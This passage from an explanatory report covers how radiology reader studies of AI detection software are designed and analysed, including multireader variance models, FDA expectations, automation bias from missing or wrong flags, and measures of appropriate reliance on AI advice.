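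Twilt and colleagues allowed for both with a method that Obuchowski and Rockette published in 1995. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* writes its model as

θ̂ᵢⱼ = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

The terms are:

- **θ̂ᵢⱼ** is the AUC that reader j achieved in condition i, which here means without flags or with them.
- **μ** is the overall level of accuracy.
- **τᵢ** is the effect of the condition. The difference between its two values is the average gain from flags, which the study sets out to estimate.
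- **Rⱼ** is how much better or worse reader j is than the average reader, whatever the condition.
- **(τR)ᵢⱼ** is the reader's personal response to the condition. It is large when some readers gain a lot from flags and others gain nothing.
- **εᵢⱼ** is the remaining error, which arises largely because a different set of cases would have given the same reader a different AUC.

In the model, μ and τ are fixed numbers, and the last three terms are random draws from normal distributions centred on zero. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters* adds that a reader's skill and personal response are independent of each other and uncorrelated with the error.

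The errors are correlated because everyone reads the same cases. If the set contains several very faint cancers, all the readers' scores fall. The model represents this correlation with three covariances. Cov₁ links one reader's errors in the two conditions, Cov₂ links different readers in the same condition, and Cov₃ links different readers in different conditions. Cov₃ cannot be negative or larger than either of the others. Statisticians usually estimate all three by recalculating the AUCs many times on altered versions of the case set, for example with one case left out each time.

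For J readers, the model implies that the average gain from flags has a variance of

(2 ÷ J) × [σ²(τR) + σ²(ε) − Cov₁ + (J − 1) × (Cov₂ − Cov₃)]

where σ²(τR) and σ²(ε) are the variances of the personal responses and the errors. Rⱼ has dropped out, since each reader serves as his or her own comparison. A reader who is poor in both conditions does no harm to the estimate.

Invented results for five readers show what difference the personal responses make:

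| Reader | AUC without flags | AUC with flags | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.88 | +0.10 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.87 | +0.06 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.87 | +0.03 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.04 |
| Average | 0.84 | 0.87 | +0.03 |

If σ²(ε) − Cov₁ is 0.00024 and Cov₂ − Cov₃ is 0.00003, the spread of the changes in the table gives an estimate of 0.00124 for σ²(τR).

An analyst interested only in these five people can leave out σ²(τR). The variance is then 0.4 × (0.00024 + 4 × 0.00003), or 0.000144, and the standard error, its square root, is 0.012. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.006 to 0.054, which excludes zero, so the gain is statistically significant. If the same five people read a new set of cases, their average would probably rise again.

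To generalize to other readers, the variance must include σ²(τR) again, which raises it to 0.00064 and the standard error to 0.025. With so few readers, the interval must also extend about 2.6 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.96, so it runs from −0.036 to 0.096 and the gain is no longer significant. The gains of readers 1 and 2 add up to more than the net improvement, and another five radiologists might include nobody like them.

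Quadrupling the number of cases would cut the errors and covariances to about a quarter but lower the standard error only from 0.025 to 0.023, because most of the uncertainty comes from the readers. With 20 readers who varied in the same way and averaged the same gain, the standard error would be 0.014 and the interval would run from about 0.001 to 0.059. Adding readers eventually stops helping, because the term with Cov₂ − Cov₃ does not shrink towards zero however many people read the same cases.

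The study of older mammography software took neither kind of sampling into account. Its significance test for sensitivity compared 589 readings with marks against 589 without as if they were all independent, but they came from 19 radiologists reading the same 31 cancers. All 19 recalled more women when they had the marks, so the increase in recalls is unlikely to depend on which radiologists took part. The gain in sensitivity is less certain than the test suggests, because 31 cancers are a small sample.

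Radiologists' time limits how many readers and cases a study can include. The FDA notes that having every reader judge every case gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases. In the prostate study, that would have meant 43,920 readings. Instead, Twilt and colleagues divided the readers and scans into six groups, each with 8 to 11 readers and 60 scans, and needed only 7,320 readings. Readers in different groups shared no cases, so a few unusual scans could affect only one group.

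### What the FDA expects from manufacturers

US regulations require makers of detection software that the FDA classes as "medical image analyzers" to show that it improves readers' performance in the intended patients. The FDA's guidance on how to show this is not binding, and the agency still lists the September 2022 version as final. The guidance does not cover triage software or software that offers a diagnosis.

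Much of the advice is meant to stop manufacturers from adjusting a study after seeing its results. The FDA recommends that they set the main measures, the statistical analysis and the rule for matching a reader's mark to a target before the study begins, and that they ask the agency to review the plan. They should justify the number of readers and cases, and train readers on cases that are not in the test set. Confidence intervals should reflect variation among both readers and cases.

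Reader studies normally compare clinicians using the software with clinicians reading unaided. If the software is meant to act as a second reader, a manufacturer may instead compare one clinician and the software with two clinicians. This is more useful for a screening programme in which two radiologists already read every mammogram.

When developers reuse a test set, they learn something about its particular cases each time they see how their program did, so later versions may improve on those cases without improving elsewhere. The FDA therefore encourages manufacturers to collect new cases after retraining a program. If they do reuse old ones, it recommends limiting each case to a small fixed number of uses, using new readers for every study, logging everyone who accesses the data, and letting developers see only summary results.

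Harrison.ai, a company that makes radiology software, petitioned the FDA in October 2025 to exempt some of this software from premarket review, according to Carey in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The FDA refused on April 1, 2026. Its reasons included variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring products already on sale, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The agency also rejected the idea that earlier clearances of similar products made further reviews unnecessary.

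### How much flags helped

Fourteen American radiologists took part in a 2019 test of Transpara on 240 mammograms, 100 of which showed cancer. *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Sonio Suspect, a program that checks ultrasound images for eight signs of abnormal development in the brain, chest and abdomen. Like the prostate and tomosynthesis studies, both used a crossover design with at least four weeks between sessions and showed flags while the reader was working.

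| Study | Readers | Cases | AUC without and with flags | Sensitivity without and with flags | Specificity without and with flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography, 2019 | 14 | 240 exams | 0.87, 0.89 | 83%, 86% | 77%, 79% |
| Tomosynthesis, 2019 | 24 | 260 exams | 0.795, 0.852 | 77.0%, 85.0% | 62.7%, 69.6% |
| Prostate MRI, 2025 | 61 | 360 exams | 0.882, 0.916 | 94.3%, 96.8% | 46.7%, 50.1% |
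| Fetal ultrasound, 2026 | 13 | 750 images | 0.689, 0.909 | 54.2%, 88.5% | 80.7%, 87.9% |

The AUC rose significantly in every study. These readers found more targets without raising more false alarms on average, unlike the radiologists who used the older mammography software, although the rise in specificity in the 2019 mammography study could be due to chance. The newer programs therefore seem to have improved readers' judgement, at least on test sets.

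The average gain in the prostate study was small, but many individual results changed in both directions. Across 3,660 pairs of readings, readers with flags changed 278 results from negative to positive and 330 from positive to negative. The cancer rates that Twilt and colleagues give for these groups imply that about 54 of the new positives were in men with cancer and about 224 were false alarms. Of the new negatives, about 309 were withdrawn false alarms and about 21 were newly missed cancers.

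Some of those changes would have happened anyway, because radiologists who reread a scan after a month do not always agree with themselves. The study had no group that read the scans twice without flags to measure this. The net effect is still a fair estimate of the average benefit, since random changes should occur equally in both conditions. The 21 lost cancers may include some that readers dismissed because of the software, but the average results do not distinguish these from cancers lost through ordinary inconsistency.

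The software alone had an AUC of 0.947, higher than the readers achieved with its help, so they evidently did not use all the information it gave them. Twilt and colleagues suggest that longer training might have helped, as each reader had practised on only six exams. The comparison may also favour the software, which had already performed well on cases from the same research project. Most of the test scans came from three Dutch centres whose scans the developers had also used to calibrate the software's scores.

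The gain in the fetal ultrasound study was far larger. The AUC rose by 0.219 (confidence interval 0.185 to 0.253), and sensitivity rose for all 13 physicians. But their unaided performance was poor, probably in part because of the study's design. Morisset and colleagues did not tell the physicians which abnormalities the software could detect. Unaided, the physicians could report anything they noticed, but the analysis counted only the eight signs on the software's list. With the software's help, they saw a list of the signs relevant to each image, with its verdict on each.

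The flags told the physicians which signs to check for and also suggested whether each sign was present. A physician who might not have thought to check for a missing cavum septum pellucidum, a small fluid-filled space in the brain, would see it named on the screen. A paper checklist of the same signs might have produced some of the gain, but the study cannot show how much because it had no group with the list but without the verdicts. The benefit is still real for a clinic that uses neither a checklist nor the software, but not all of it comes from the software's ability to recognise abnormalities.

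There are other reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect. Physicians saw single still images, but in practice they would usually have a whole examination with video. Some did not spend most of their working time on fetal scans. The reference standard was the majority opinion of three experts looking at the same image, so a correct answer meant agreeing with them about what was visible, not necessarily identifying a baby with a malformation. The 750 images came from only 287 examinations, but the analysis counted each image as a separate case, which may make the result look more precise than it is.

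### Reading time as an outcome

A concurrent reader may be worth having even if it doesn't make radiologists more accurate, provided it makes them faster and no less accurate. Conant and colleagues designed their study around that possibility, using tomosynthesis, which takes almost twice as long to read as ordinary mammography because the radiologist has to scroll through the slices. The study's two main goals were to show that reading time fell and that AUC with flags was not more than 0.05 below AUC without them. The researchers tested whether accuracy had improved only after meeting both goals.

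Average reading time fell from 64.1 to 30.4 seconds, a reduction of 52.7% by the study's method of averaging. Sensitivity and specificity both rose, so the radiologists were evidently not just paying less attention to the images. However, they knew they were being timed, and they had no earlier images or patient history to consult. Timing ended when they decided whether the exam contained a suspicious lesion. In a clinic, radiologists also compare old exams and write reports, so a 34-second reduction would be a smaller proportion of the total time.

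The 2019 mammography study found no overall saving in reading time. Radiologists averaged 146 seconds per exam without the software and 149 seconds with it, a difference that could easily be chance. With the software, they read exams with low AI scores 11% faster and exams with high scores 2% more slowly. The test set contained many more suspicious exams than a screening programme would, and the study estimated that the software would save about 4.5% of reading time with a normal mix. A test set enriched with cancers can therefore hide a time saving that comes from easy cases.

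In the ultrasound study, the average time per image fell from 40 to 23 seconds. Morisset and colleagues describe randomising the order of the images, but they do not describe randomising which condition came first. If most of the physicians began with the unaided session, some of the reduction would come from practice. The times also cover only the interpretation of an image that somebody else had taken and selected. Twilt and colleagues had the most diverse group of readers in the four studies but did not measure efficiency.

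A sequential study can measure only how much time the extra step adds, which is the relevant cost for a second reader.

### Who paid for the study

Manufacturers have strong reasons to run reader studies, since regulators ask for them and hospitals want evidence before buying. iCAD, which makes the tomosynthesis software, funded the study by Conant and colleagues. Four of the seven authors worked for the company and two others were its consultants. One of those consultants, a statistician, selected the final cases at random from a larger pool to match preset targets and programmed the analysis. An outside firm ran the reading sessions, and its medical director set the reference standard and controlled the data. ScreenPoint paid for the 2019 test of Transpara and employed some of the authors. The ultrasound study lists Sonio among its authors' affiliations. Its data are not public for intellectual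 property reasons, but other researchers may request them.

None of this shows that the results are wrong. Nor do the four studies show that company funding is associated with larger gains, since the smallest rise in AUC came from the study that ScreenPoint funded. But a developer can influence the outcome through choices that each look reasonable, such as recruiting less specialised readers, leaving out certain cancers or not telling readers what the software looks for. It can also choose not to publish a study that fails. Publishing the study plan before the readings begin and having an independent team choose the cases both guard against some of this.

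The prostate study had public funding from the Netherlands and the European Union, and its funders had no part in the design or analysis. Its researchers fixed their statistical plan in advance. Even so, the consortium that ran the study had developed the software, so its members had an interest in its success.

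## How reviewers respond to right, wrong and missing flags

Flags can harm some patients even when a reader study shows an average gain. In the prostate study by Twilt and colleagues, overall sensitivity rose, but readers with flags missed about 21 cancers that they had reported without flags. Flags help reviewers find marked targets but can make them less likely to find unmarked ones. The average change depends on the size of both effects and on how many targets the system flags.

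### Splitting the average

Let s be the system's sensitivity, h₁ the chance that the reviewer reports a flagged target, and h₀ the chance that the reviewer reports an unflagged one. Then

assisted sensitivity = s × h₁ + (1 − s) × h₀

Suppose a reviewer working alone finds 75% of targets. With the system running, she reports 85% of the flagged targets but only 50% of the unflagged ones. If the system flags 90% of targets, her assisted sensitivity is 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.50, or 81.5%. If it flags 70%, her sensitivity is 74.5%, slightly lower than when she works alone. The system has to flag about 71% of targets for her to do as well with it as without it.

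To separate help from harm, a study also needs the unaided results for the same two groups of targets. Call these u₁ for the targets that the system flags and u₀ for those it misses:

change in sensitivity = s × (h₁ − u₁) − (1 − s) × (u₀ − h₀)

If u₁ and u₀ are both 75% and the system flags 90% of targets, the flags add 9 percentage points and the missing flags subtract 2.5. A study that reports only the net gain of 6.5 points does not show the 2.5-point loss.

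A matching sum covers the target-free cases:

assisted false-positive rate = q × f₁ + (1 − q) × f₀

Here q is the share of target-free cases that the system flags, and f₁ and f₀ are the chances that the reviewer wrongly reports a target when such a case is flagged and when it is not. Suppose the reviewer raises a false alarm in 10% of target-free cases when working alone, and with the system in 20% of those it flags and 5% of the rest. If the system flags 20% of target-free cases, her false-alarm rate falls to 8%. If it flags half of them, the rate rises to 12.5%. The absence of a flag can therefore be useful, because it reassures the reviewer and so prevents some false alarms, though it also makes her miss some targets. When one case can receive many flags, evaluators can instead multiply the false flags per case by the share that the reviewer accepts, then add her other false alarms per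 case.

The same reviewer's response rates can change with the system's threshold, because a different threshold leaves different targets unflagged and produces different false flags, which may be easier or harder to judge. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested this with 801 untrained people and pairs of faces that commercial recognition software had wrongly matched. Stricter thresholds let fewer false matches through, but reviewers were less likely to catch the ones that remained. The reviewers never saw the software's decisions, so the decline came from harder pairs rather than trust in the software. An evaluator who measures f₁ at one threshold therefore can't assume that it holds at another.

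### When the system misses a target

Automation bias can involve missing flags as well as wrong ones. Alberdi and colleagues drew attention to missing flags in a 2004 mammography study. Two groups of readers judged the same films, one with prompts from an older detection program that had failed to mark many of the cancers correctly. The readers with prompts found fewer cancers, and the gap was widest for the cancers the program had failed on. However, differences between the two groups of readers may have contributed to the gap.

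*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared how ten readers from the British breast screening programme read the same 60 mammograms with and without AI. The readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, first worked unaided. Six weeks later they used Lunit software, which marked every region it scored at least 10 out of 100. Eye-tracking equipment recorded their fixations, when the gaze rests on one spot. The researchers chose an unusual mix of cases in which the software had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and wrongly flagged 14 of the 20 cancer-free exams. The full study appeared in *Radiology* on July 14, 2026.

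| Cases | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers the software missed | Median sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
| Cancers the software missed | Fixations per second | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Cancer-free exams it flagged | Median specificity | 21% | 39% |
| Cancer-free exams it flagged | Length of a fixation | 0.56 s | 0.54 s |

A drop of 32 percentage points is large, but it applies only to cancers that the software misses. If the software missed 10% of cancers and medians behaved like averages, overall sensitivity would fall by about 3 points. Readers would need to gain about 4 points on the flagged cancers to make up for it. In the study, the software missed 35% of cancers, so the same calculation gives a loss of about 11 points.

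The rise in specificity is harder to explain, since readers recalled fewer of the cancer-free exams that the software had wrongly flagged. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal exam on which six of the ten readers marked a false finding when unaided. With the software, only two did, although it showed three prompts, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. A reader worried about a spot may take a low score as a reason to dismiss it.

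Readers may also have become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. Everyone read unaided first, so the study cannot separate the software's effect from the effect of reading order. A general reluctance would also have reduced sensitivity on the 26 cancers that the software did flag. The eye-tracking results are some evidence against a general change, because the researchers saw changes in visual search only where the software was wrong, according to Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. Hall also reports that the readers had little experience with AI and that the study tested only one company's product.

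Taib and colleagues advise developers to reduce missed cancers without adding prompts, which made reading take longer. Lowering the threshold would add prompts, so meeting both goals requires more accurate software.

A week later, *Radiology* published a study in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists. This is compatible with the finding of Taib and colleagues, although AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* presents the two as pointing in opposite directions. Taib and colleagues measured what happens when the software misses a cancer, while the later study measured an overall rate. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites a pathology experiment in which an AI assistant both improved overall performance and led readers to follow wrong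 suggestions on hard cases.

### When the system gives wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a widely cited experiment on wrong advice that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

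| Readers' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps are larger than the harm from wrong advice, because they compare it with right advice, which probably helped the readers. For example, if inexperienced readers would have rated 65% correctly with no suggestion, right advice would account for about 15 points of the 60-point gap. A suggested rating also leaves less to the reviewer than a flag does, because it gives the answer as well as the place to look.

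### When reviewers reject right flags

Reviewers can also lose the benefit of good flags by ignoring them. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, tested an AI model that screens X-rays for intussusception, an emergency in which part of a small child's bowel slides inside the next part. Ultrasound diagnoses the condition reliably, but many hospitals first take an X-ray, on which it is hard to see. Three readers judged X-rays from 158 children, 49 of whom had the condition, first without the model and then, six months later, with its scores and a heat map of the areas that had most influenced them.

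| | Sensitivity without and with AI | Specificity without and with AI |
|---|---|---|
| First-year resident | 59.2%, 51.0% | 55.0%, 92.7% |
| Second-year resident | 42.9%, 40.8% | 87.2%, 92.7% |
| Pediatric radiologist | 46.9%, 51.0% | 89.0%, 93.6% |
| All three readers | 49.7%, 47.6% | 77.1%, 93.0% |
| Software alone | 81.7% | 81.7% |

Based on its sensitivity, the software correctly flagged 40 of the 49 affected children, so the three readers together saw 120 correct flags. With the software's help, they correctly reported the condition 70 times. Even if all 70 reports were for children the software had flagged, the readers rejected 50 of the 120 correct flags, or 42%, so h₁ was at most 58%.

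Readers may not have recognized some of those flags as positive results. The software counted any score above about 0.30 as positive, but readers saw one score for the condition and another for its absence. If the two scores add up to 1, a child with intussusception who scores 0.40 counts as a correct detection in the software's results, while the reader sees a score of 0.60 for "no intussusception". A study that shows scores to readers but judges the software at a threshold should also report how readers responded at each score level.

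The gain in specificity came mostly from the first-year resident. The two readings were six months apart, a long time in a new radiologist's training, so experience may explain part of that improvement. Lee and colleagues also report that the readers' overall AUC rose from 0.640 to 0.792, but no individual reader exceeded 0.723 with the software. The three readers' individual AUCs rose by about 0.07 on average.

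### Four explanations

Reviewers may miss an unflagged target because they search less. Eye-tracking offers some support, but the changes Taib and colleagues measured were small. For the missed cancers, readers made 6% fewer fixations per second, while their sensitivity fell by almost half. This fixation rate is an average over the whole exam, so it cannot show whether a reader's gaze ever reached the cancer. Narrower search is also not always harmful. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists with AI looked more at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, and were more accurate.

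If reduced search causes the misses, showing the flags only after a full unaided reading should prevent most of them. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* makes this point about second readers for chest X-rays. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, compared showing the AI's output from the start with showing it after an unaided pass, using eight professionals who count brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Their counts were more accurate when they saw the output after their own pass, but the work took longer and most of them preferred having it from the start. The extra pass may itself have improved accuracy, as in any sequential study.

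Deference is a different problem, in which the reviewer sees the target but trusts the system's judgement more than their own. An initial unaided reading would then give little protection, because the reviewer would withdraw a correct finding once the system disagreed. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues that tested this. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's suspicion ratings by one category. Readers saw the AI's rating before giving their own in half of the altered cases, and after giving an initial rating in the other half. They followed the wrong rating in 36.1% of altered cases when it came first, and changed a correct rating to match it in 33.9% when it came second. Less searching can't explain those changes, because the readers had already given the correct rating.

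Reviewers' stated reasons are weaker evidence, but they suggest that both processes occur. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents who changed a rating were fairly evenly split in their reasons. Some said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, some said they trusted it more than themselves, and the rest gave other or unclear reasons. When residents changed only their confidence, they mainly cited trust in the AI.

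Distrust has the opposite effect and might explain the rejected flags in the intussusception study. If so, readers should accept more correct flags after seeing proof that the software is accurate. But they may have rejected the flags because they saw nothing abnormal in the marked area. A radiologist may be unwilling to report a disease they can't see, however accurate the software is. To separate these explanations, researchers could tell half of the readers the software's measured accuracy, and ask all of them whether they can see the abnormality in the marked area.

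A reviewer may also trust the system about as much as it deserves and still combine its evidence badly with their own. Agarwal and colleagues tested AI predictions with radiologists in 2023. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), average performance did not improve, because the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its evidence as independent of their own.

How much a flag should change a reviewer's estimate depends on whether the system's evidence is independent of the reviewer's. Suppose 10% of cases contain a target, so the odds are 1 to 9. The reviewer notices a shadow that is four times as common in cases with a target as in cases without one, which raises the odds to 4 to 9, or 31%. The system then flags the case, and its flags are also four times as common when a target is present. If its evidence is independent of the reviewer's, the odds rise to 16 to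 9, or 64%. If the system reacted only to the same shadow, the flag adds no information and the probability stays at 31%. Reviewers who multiply both factors every time will be overconfident whenever they and the system use the same clue, while those who give the AI too little weight will stay too close to their first opinion when the system has detected something they missed.

Researchers can test this by asking reviewers for a probability before and after they see the flag, then estimating how much weight each reviewer gave the system's score. Reviewers who give the score too little weight would mainly change their estimates only slightly when they disagree with the system, while those who count the same evidence twice would mainly be overconfident when they agree with it.

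An experiment could separate most of these explanations by removing correct flags at random. Some readers would see a target with its flag, others would see the same target with the system running but no flag on it, and a third group would have no system. Random removal would make the targets without flags no harder than the others, unlike the cancers that real software misses. Eye-tracking would show whether readers who missed the target had looked at it. Varying whether the flags come before or after an unaided reading would show whether an undistracted search protects against the loss.

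### Differences between reviewers

Individual responses also vary widely around the average. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who would benefit from AI assistance.

That seems to conflict with other studies. The most experienced readers resisted wrong advice best in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, and non-experts gained more than experts in the prostate study. In the experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, the least experienced radiologists followed 41.7% of the wrong ratings that came first, against 30.0% for the most experienced, but each experience group contained only two people. The studies also measured different things. Experience may protect against deliberately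 wrong advice without predicting the net effect of a real system, which also depends on how much the reader gains from correct flags. Even where groups differ on average, they can overlap too much to predict how one person will respond.

Chance can also make weak readers appear to benefit most. Some readers who score badly without flags are unlucky with the cases in that session, and they would score higher in another session even if the flags did nothing. A study can avoid this by ranking readers on one set of unaided cases and measuring their gain from flags on a different set.

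Measuring one reviewer's response to missing flags takes many cases. In the mammography study, each reader judged only 14 cancers that the software had missed. With so few cases, a detection rate of 39% would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so a hospital could not use such a test to distinguish a reader who relies too much on the software from one who scored poorly by chance.

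### Measuring appropriate reliance

A reviewer relies on a system appropriately when he or she accepts its advice where it is right and resists it where it is wrong. The simplest measure, the share of advice that reviewers accept, cannot show this, because it rises with good and bad acceptance alike. Sequential studies allow better measures, since they record the reviewer's answer before and after the advice:

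correct acceptance = wrong first answers changed to match right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

correct resistance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

One minus correct acceptance is often called under-reliance, and one minus correct resistance over-reliance.

Suppose a reviewer answers yes or no on 1,000 cases and is right on 800 of them at first, while the system is right on 900. If their errors are unrelated, the reviewer is wrong and the system right on 180 cases, and the reviewer is right and the system wrong on 80.

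| Reviewer's behaviour | Correct acceptance | Correct resistance | Final right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores all advice | 0% | 100% | 800 |
| Follows all advice | 100% | 0% | 900 |
| Chooses between them | 70% | 70% | 902 |

A score that averaged the two percentages would rate the first two reviewers equally, although one makes twice as many errors as the other. It would rate the third far above the second, although their results differ by only two cases in 1,000. Acceptance matters more here because the reviewer has 180 chances to gain from the system and only 80 to lose. Where missed targets do more harm than false alarms, a useful measure would also have to give them more weight.

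The measures also score decisions by their outcomes. A reviewer who is only 60% sure of an answer, and knows that the system is right 95% of the time in such cases, should follow it. In the 5% of cases where the system is wrong, the measure will count that sensible decision as over-reliance. A fairer test compares reviewers with the best result anyone could achieve from the information they had. In the table above, a reviewer who cannot tell good advice from bad should always follow the system, since it is right in 69% of their disagreements. The third reviewer followed it too seldom, in 150 of the 260 disagreements, but he chose those cases well. If he had chosen 150 disagreements at random, he would have got about 858 answers right, so his ability to tell good advice from bad gained him about 44 right answers.

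If readers don't record an answer before seeing the AI's rating, researchers can mistake agreement for reliance. In the experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, some of the readers who saw the altered AI rating first and matched it would have made the same error alone. Their unaided accuracy on the unaltered cases was 86.2%, so they also made errors without bad advice. Subtracting the rate at which the same readers chose that wrong category unaided from the rate at which they matched the altered rating would give a better estimate of the AI's influence. Recording a first answer solves this problem, but the result may not apply to readers who see the AI's rating from the start.

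These difficulties also affect tests of remedies. When Pesapane and colleagues added heat maps showing what had influenced the AI, readers followed 17.8% of the wrong ratings that came first, down from 36.1%. But the heat maps came in the third and last session, when the radiologists had already read the same exams twice. In an earlier experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, which AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* covers, deliberately biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. Adding explanations raised it only to 63.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

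### Comparing the pair with the better of human and AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on many kinds of task, published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the spread of the scores and corrects for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone (g = −0.23).

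Software can improve reviewers' performance even when they still do worse than the software alone. In the intussusception study, the average of the readers' sensitivity and specificity rose from 63% to 70% with the software, but the software alone reached 82%. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the meta-analysis found that human-AI pairs usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger partner, and better than either alone when the human was stronger. Compared with the better partner alone, pairs did worse in decision tasks, which include most work with flags, and better in tasks such as writing.

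People working with AI did better on average than people working alone, so the negative figure does not mean that flags make reviewers worse. A hospital that must have a person decide each case needs this comparison with people alone. The negative figure compares people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone, which matters to a hospital that could let the AI decide by itself or use it as a filter. Even for that hospital, the average is a poor guide to a particular system, because the pooled studies used different tasks and seldom counted a missed target as worse than a false alarm.

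Picking the better partner after seeing the results also biases the comparison slightly against the pair. If the human, the AI and the pair are equally good, random error will put either the human or the AI ahead in each experiment, and the analysis compares the pair with the higher score. When the two scores are independent and have the same standard error, the higher one is on average 0.56 standard errors too high. With a standard error of 0.15 on the scale of g, an equally good pair would appear about 0.08 worse. This bias could explain part of a −0.23 result, but not all of it.

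Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. The typical one had a single session, about 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 papers in the meta-analysis included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Berger and colleagues reanalysed the results according to whether people received this feedback and whether the AI explained its output:

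| Conditions | Pair compared with the better partner (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Only the negative result for explanations without feedback is clearly different from zero. None of the experiments varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so other differences between the studies may be responsible. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for direct tests. In cancer screening, feedback would be hard to provide during routine work because the outcome for a woman who is not recalled may take years to emerge. Training on old cases with known outcomes could provide it much sooner.

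Berger and colleagues also cite a more basic objection from Hullman and colleagues, that some experiments give participants too little information for even a perfectly rational person to work out the right response. If nobody tells participants how often the AI is right or how common the target is, a poor result may reflect the experiment's design rather than human bias.

Two years after the original meta-analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the comparison for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). They again did worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18), but only 171 of the results allowed that comparison, because most experiments never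 tested the AI alone. Pairs did better in both comparisons when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task, although those studies may have differed in other ways too.

AI agents found the papers and extracted the data for this update, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so extraction errors could have affected the results. Still, the results agree with the earlier analysis, so the shortfall probably wasn't limited to older AI. The shortfall is smaller or absent where a fixed rule combines people's independent judgements with the AI's. Berger and colleagues describe gains from such statistical combination as well documented.

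## Why test-set results change in routine work

Most of the evidence on how reviewers respond to flags comes from stored cases, where the answers didn't affect any patient's care. In routine work, targets are much rarer, and reviewers may have less time but more information about the patient. A system that helps in a test can therefore achieve little in a clinic. The clearest example is the older mammography software, which spread across the United States before anyone had measured its effect on a large scale.

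### The arithmetic of rare targets

Some of the change would occur even if reviewers behaved the same way in both settings. Suppose a system has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, both counted per case. In a test set, one case in three contains a target, while in routine work 6 in 1,000 do, which is close to the rate in breast cancer screening.

| Per 1,000 cases | One in three has a target | 6 in 1,000 have a target |
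|---|---|---|
| Flagged cases with a target | 300 | 5.4 |
| Flagged cases without a target | 67 | 99.4 |
| Share of flagged cases that are real | 82% | 5% |
| Unflagged cases that hide a target | 1 in 19 | About 1 in 1,500 |

The system distinguishes the two kinds of case equally well in both columns, but its positive predictive value falls from 82% to 5%. It would need a specificity of about 99.9% to keep that value at 82% in routine work.

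Unflagged cases also contain fewer targets in routine work, about one in 1,500 compared with one in 19 in the test set. A reader who has learned this from experience has much less reason to search an unflagged case carefully than a reader in a test.

### How people respond to rarity

The table assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when prevalence changes. That may be roughly true of software if the cases are otherwise similar, but people can change how they search and decide.

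A change in how they decide can be sensible. If a false alarm costs c and a missed target costs m, recalling a patient is worthwhile when

likelihood ratio > (c ÷ m) × (1 − p) ÷ p

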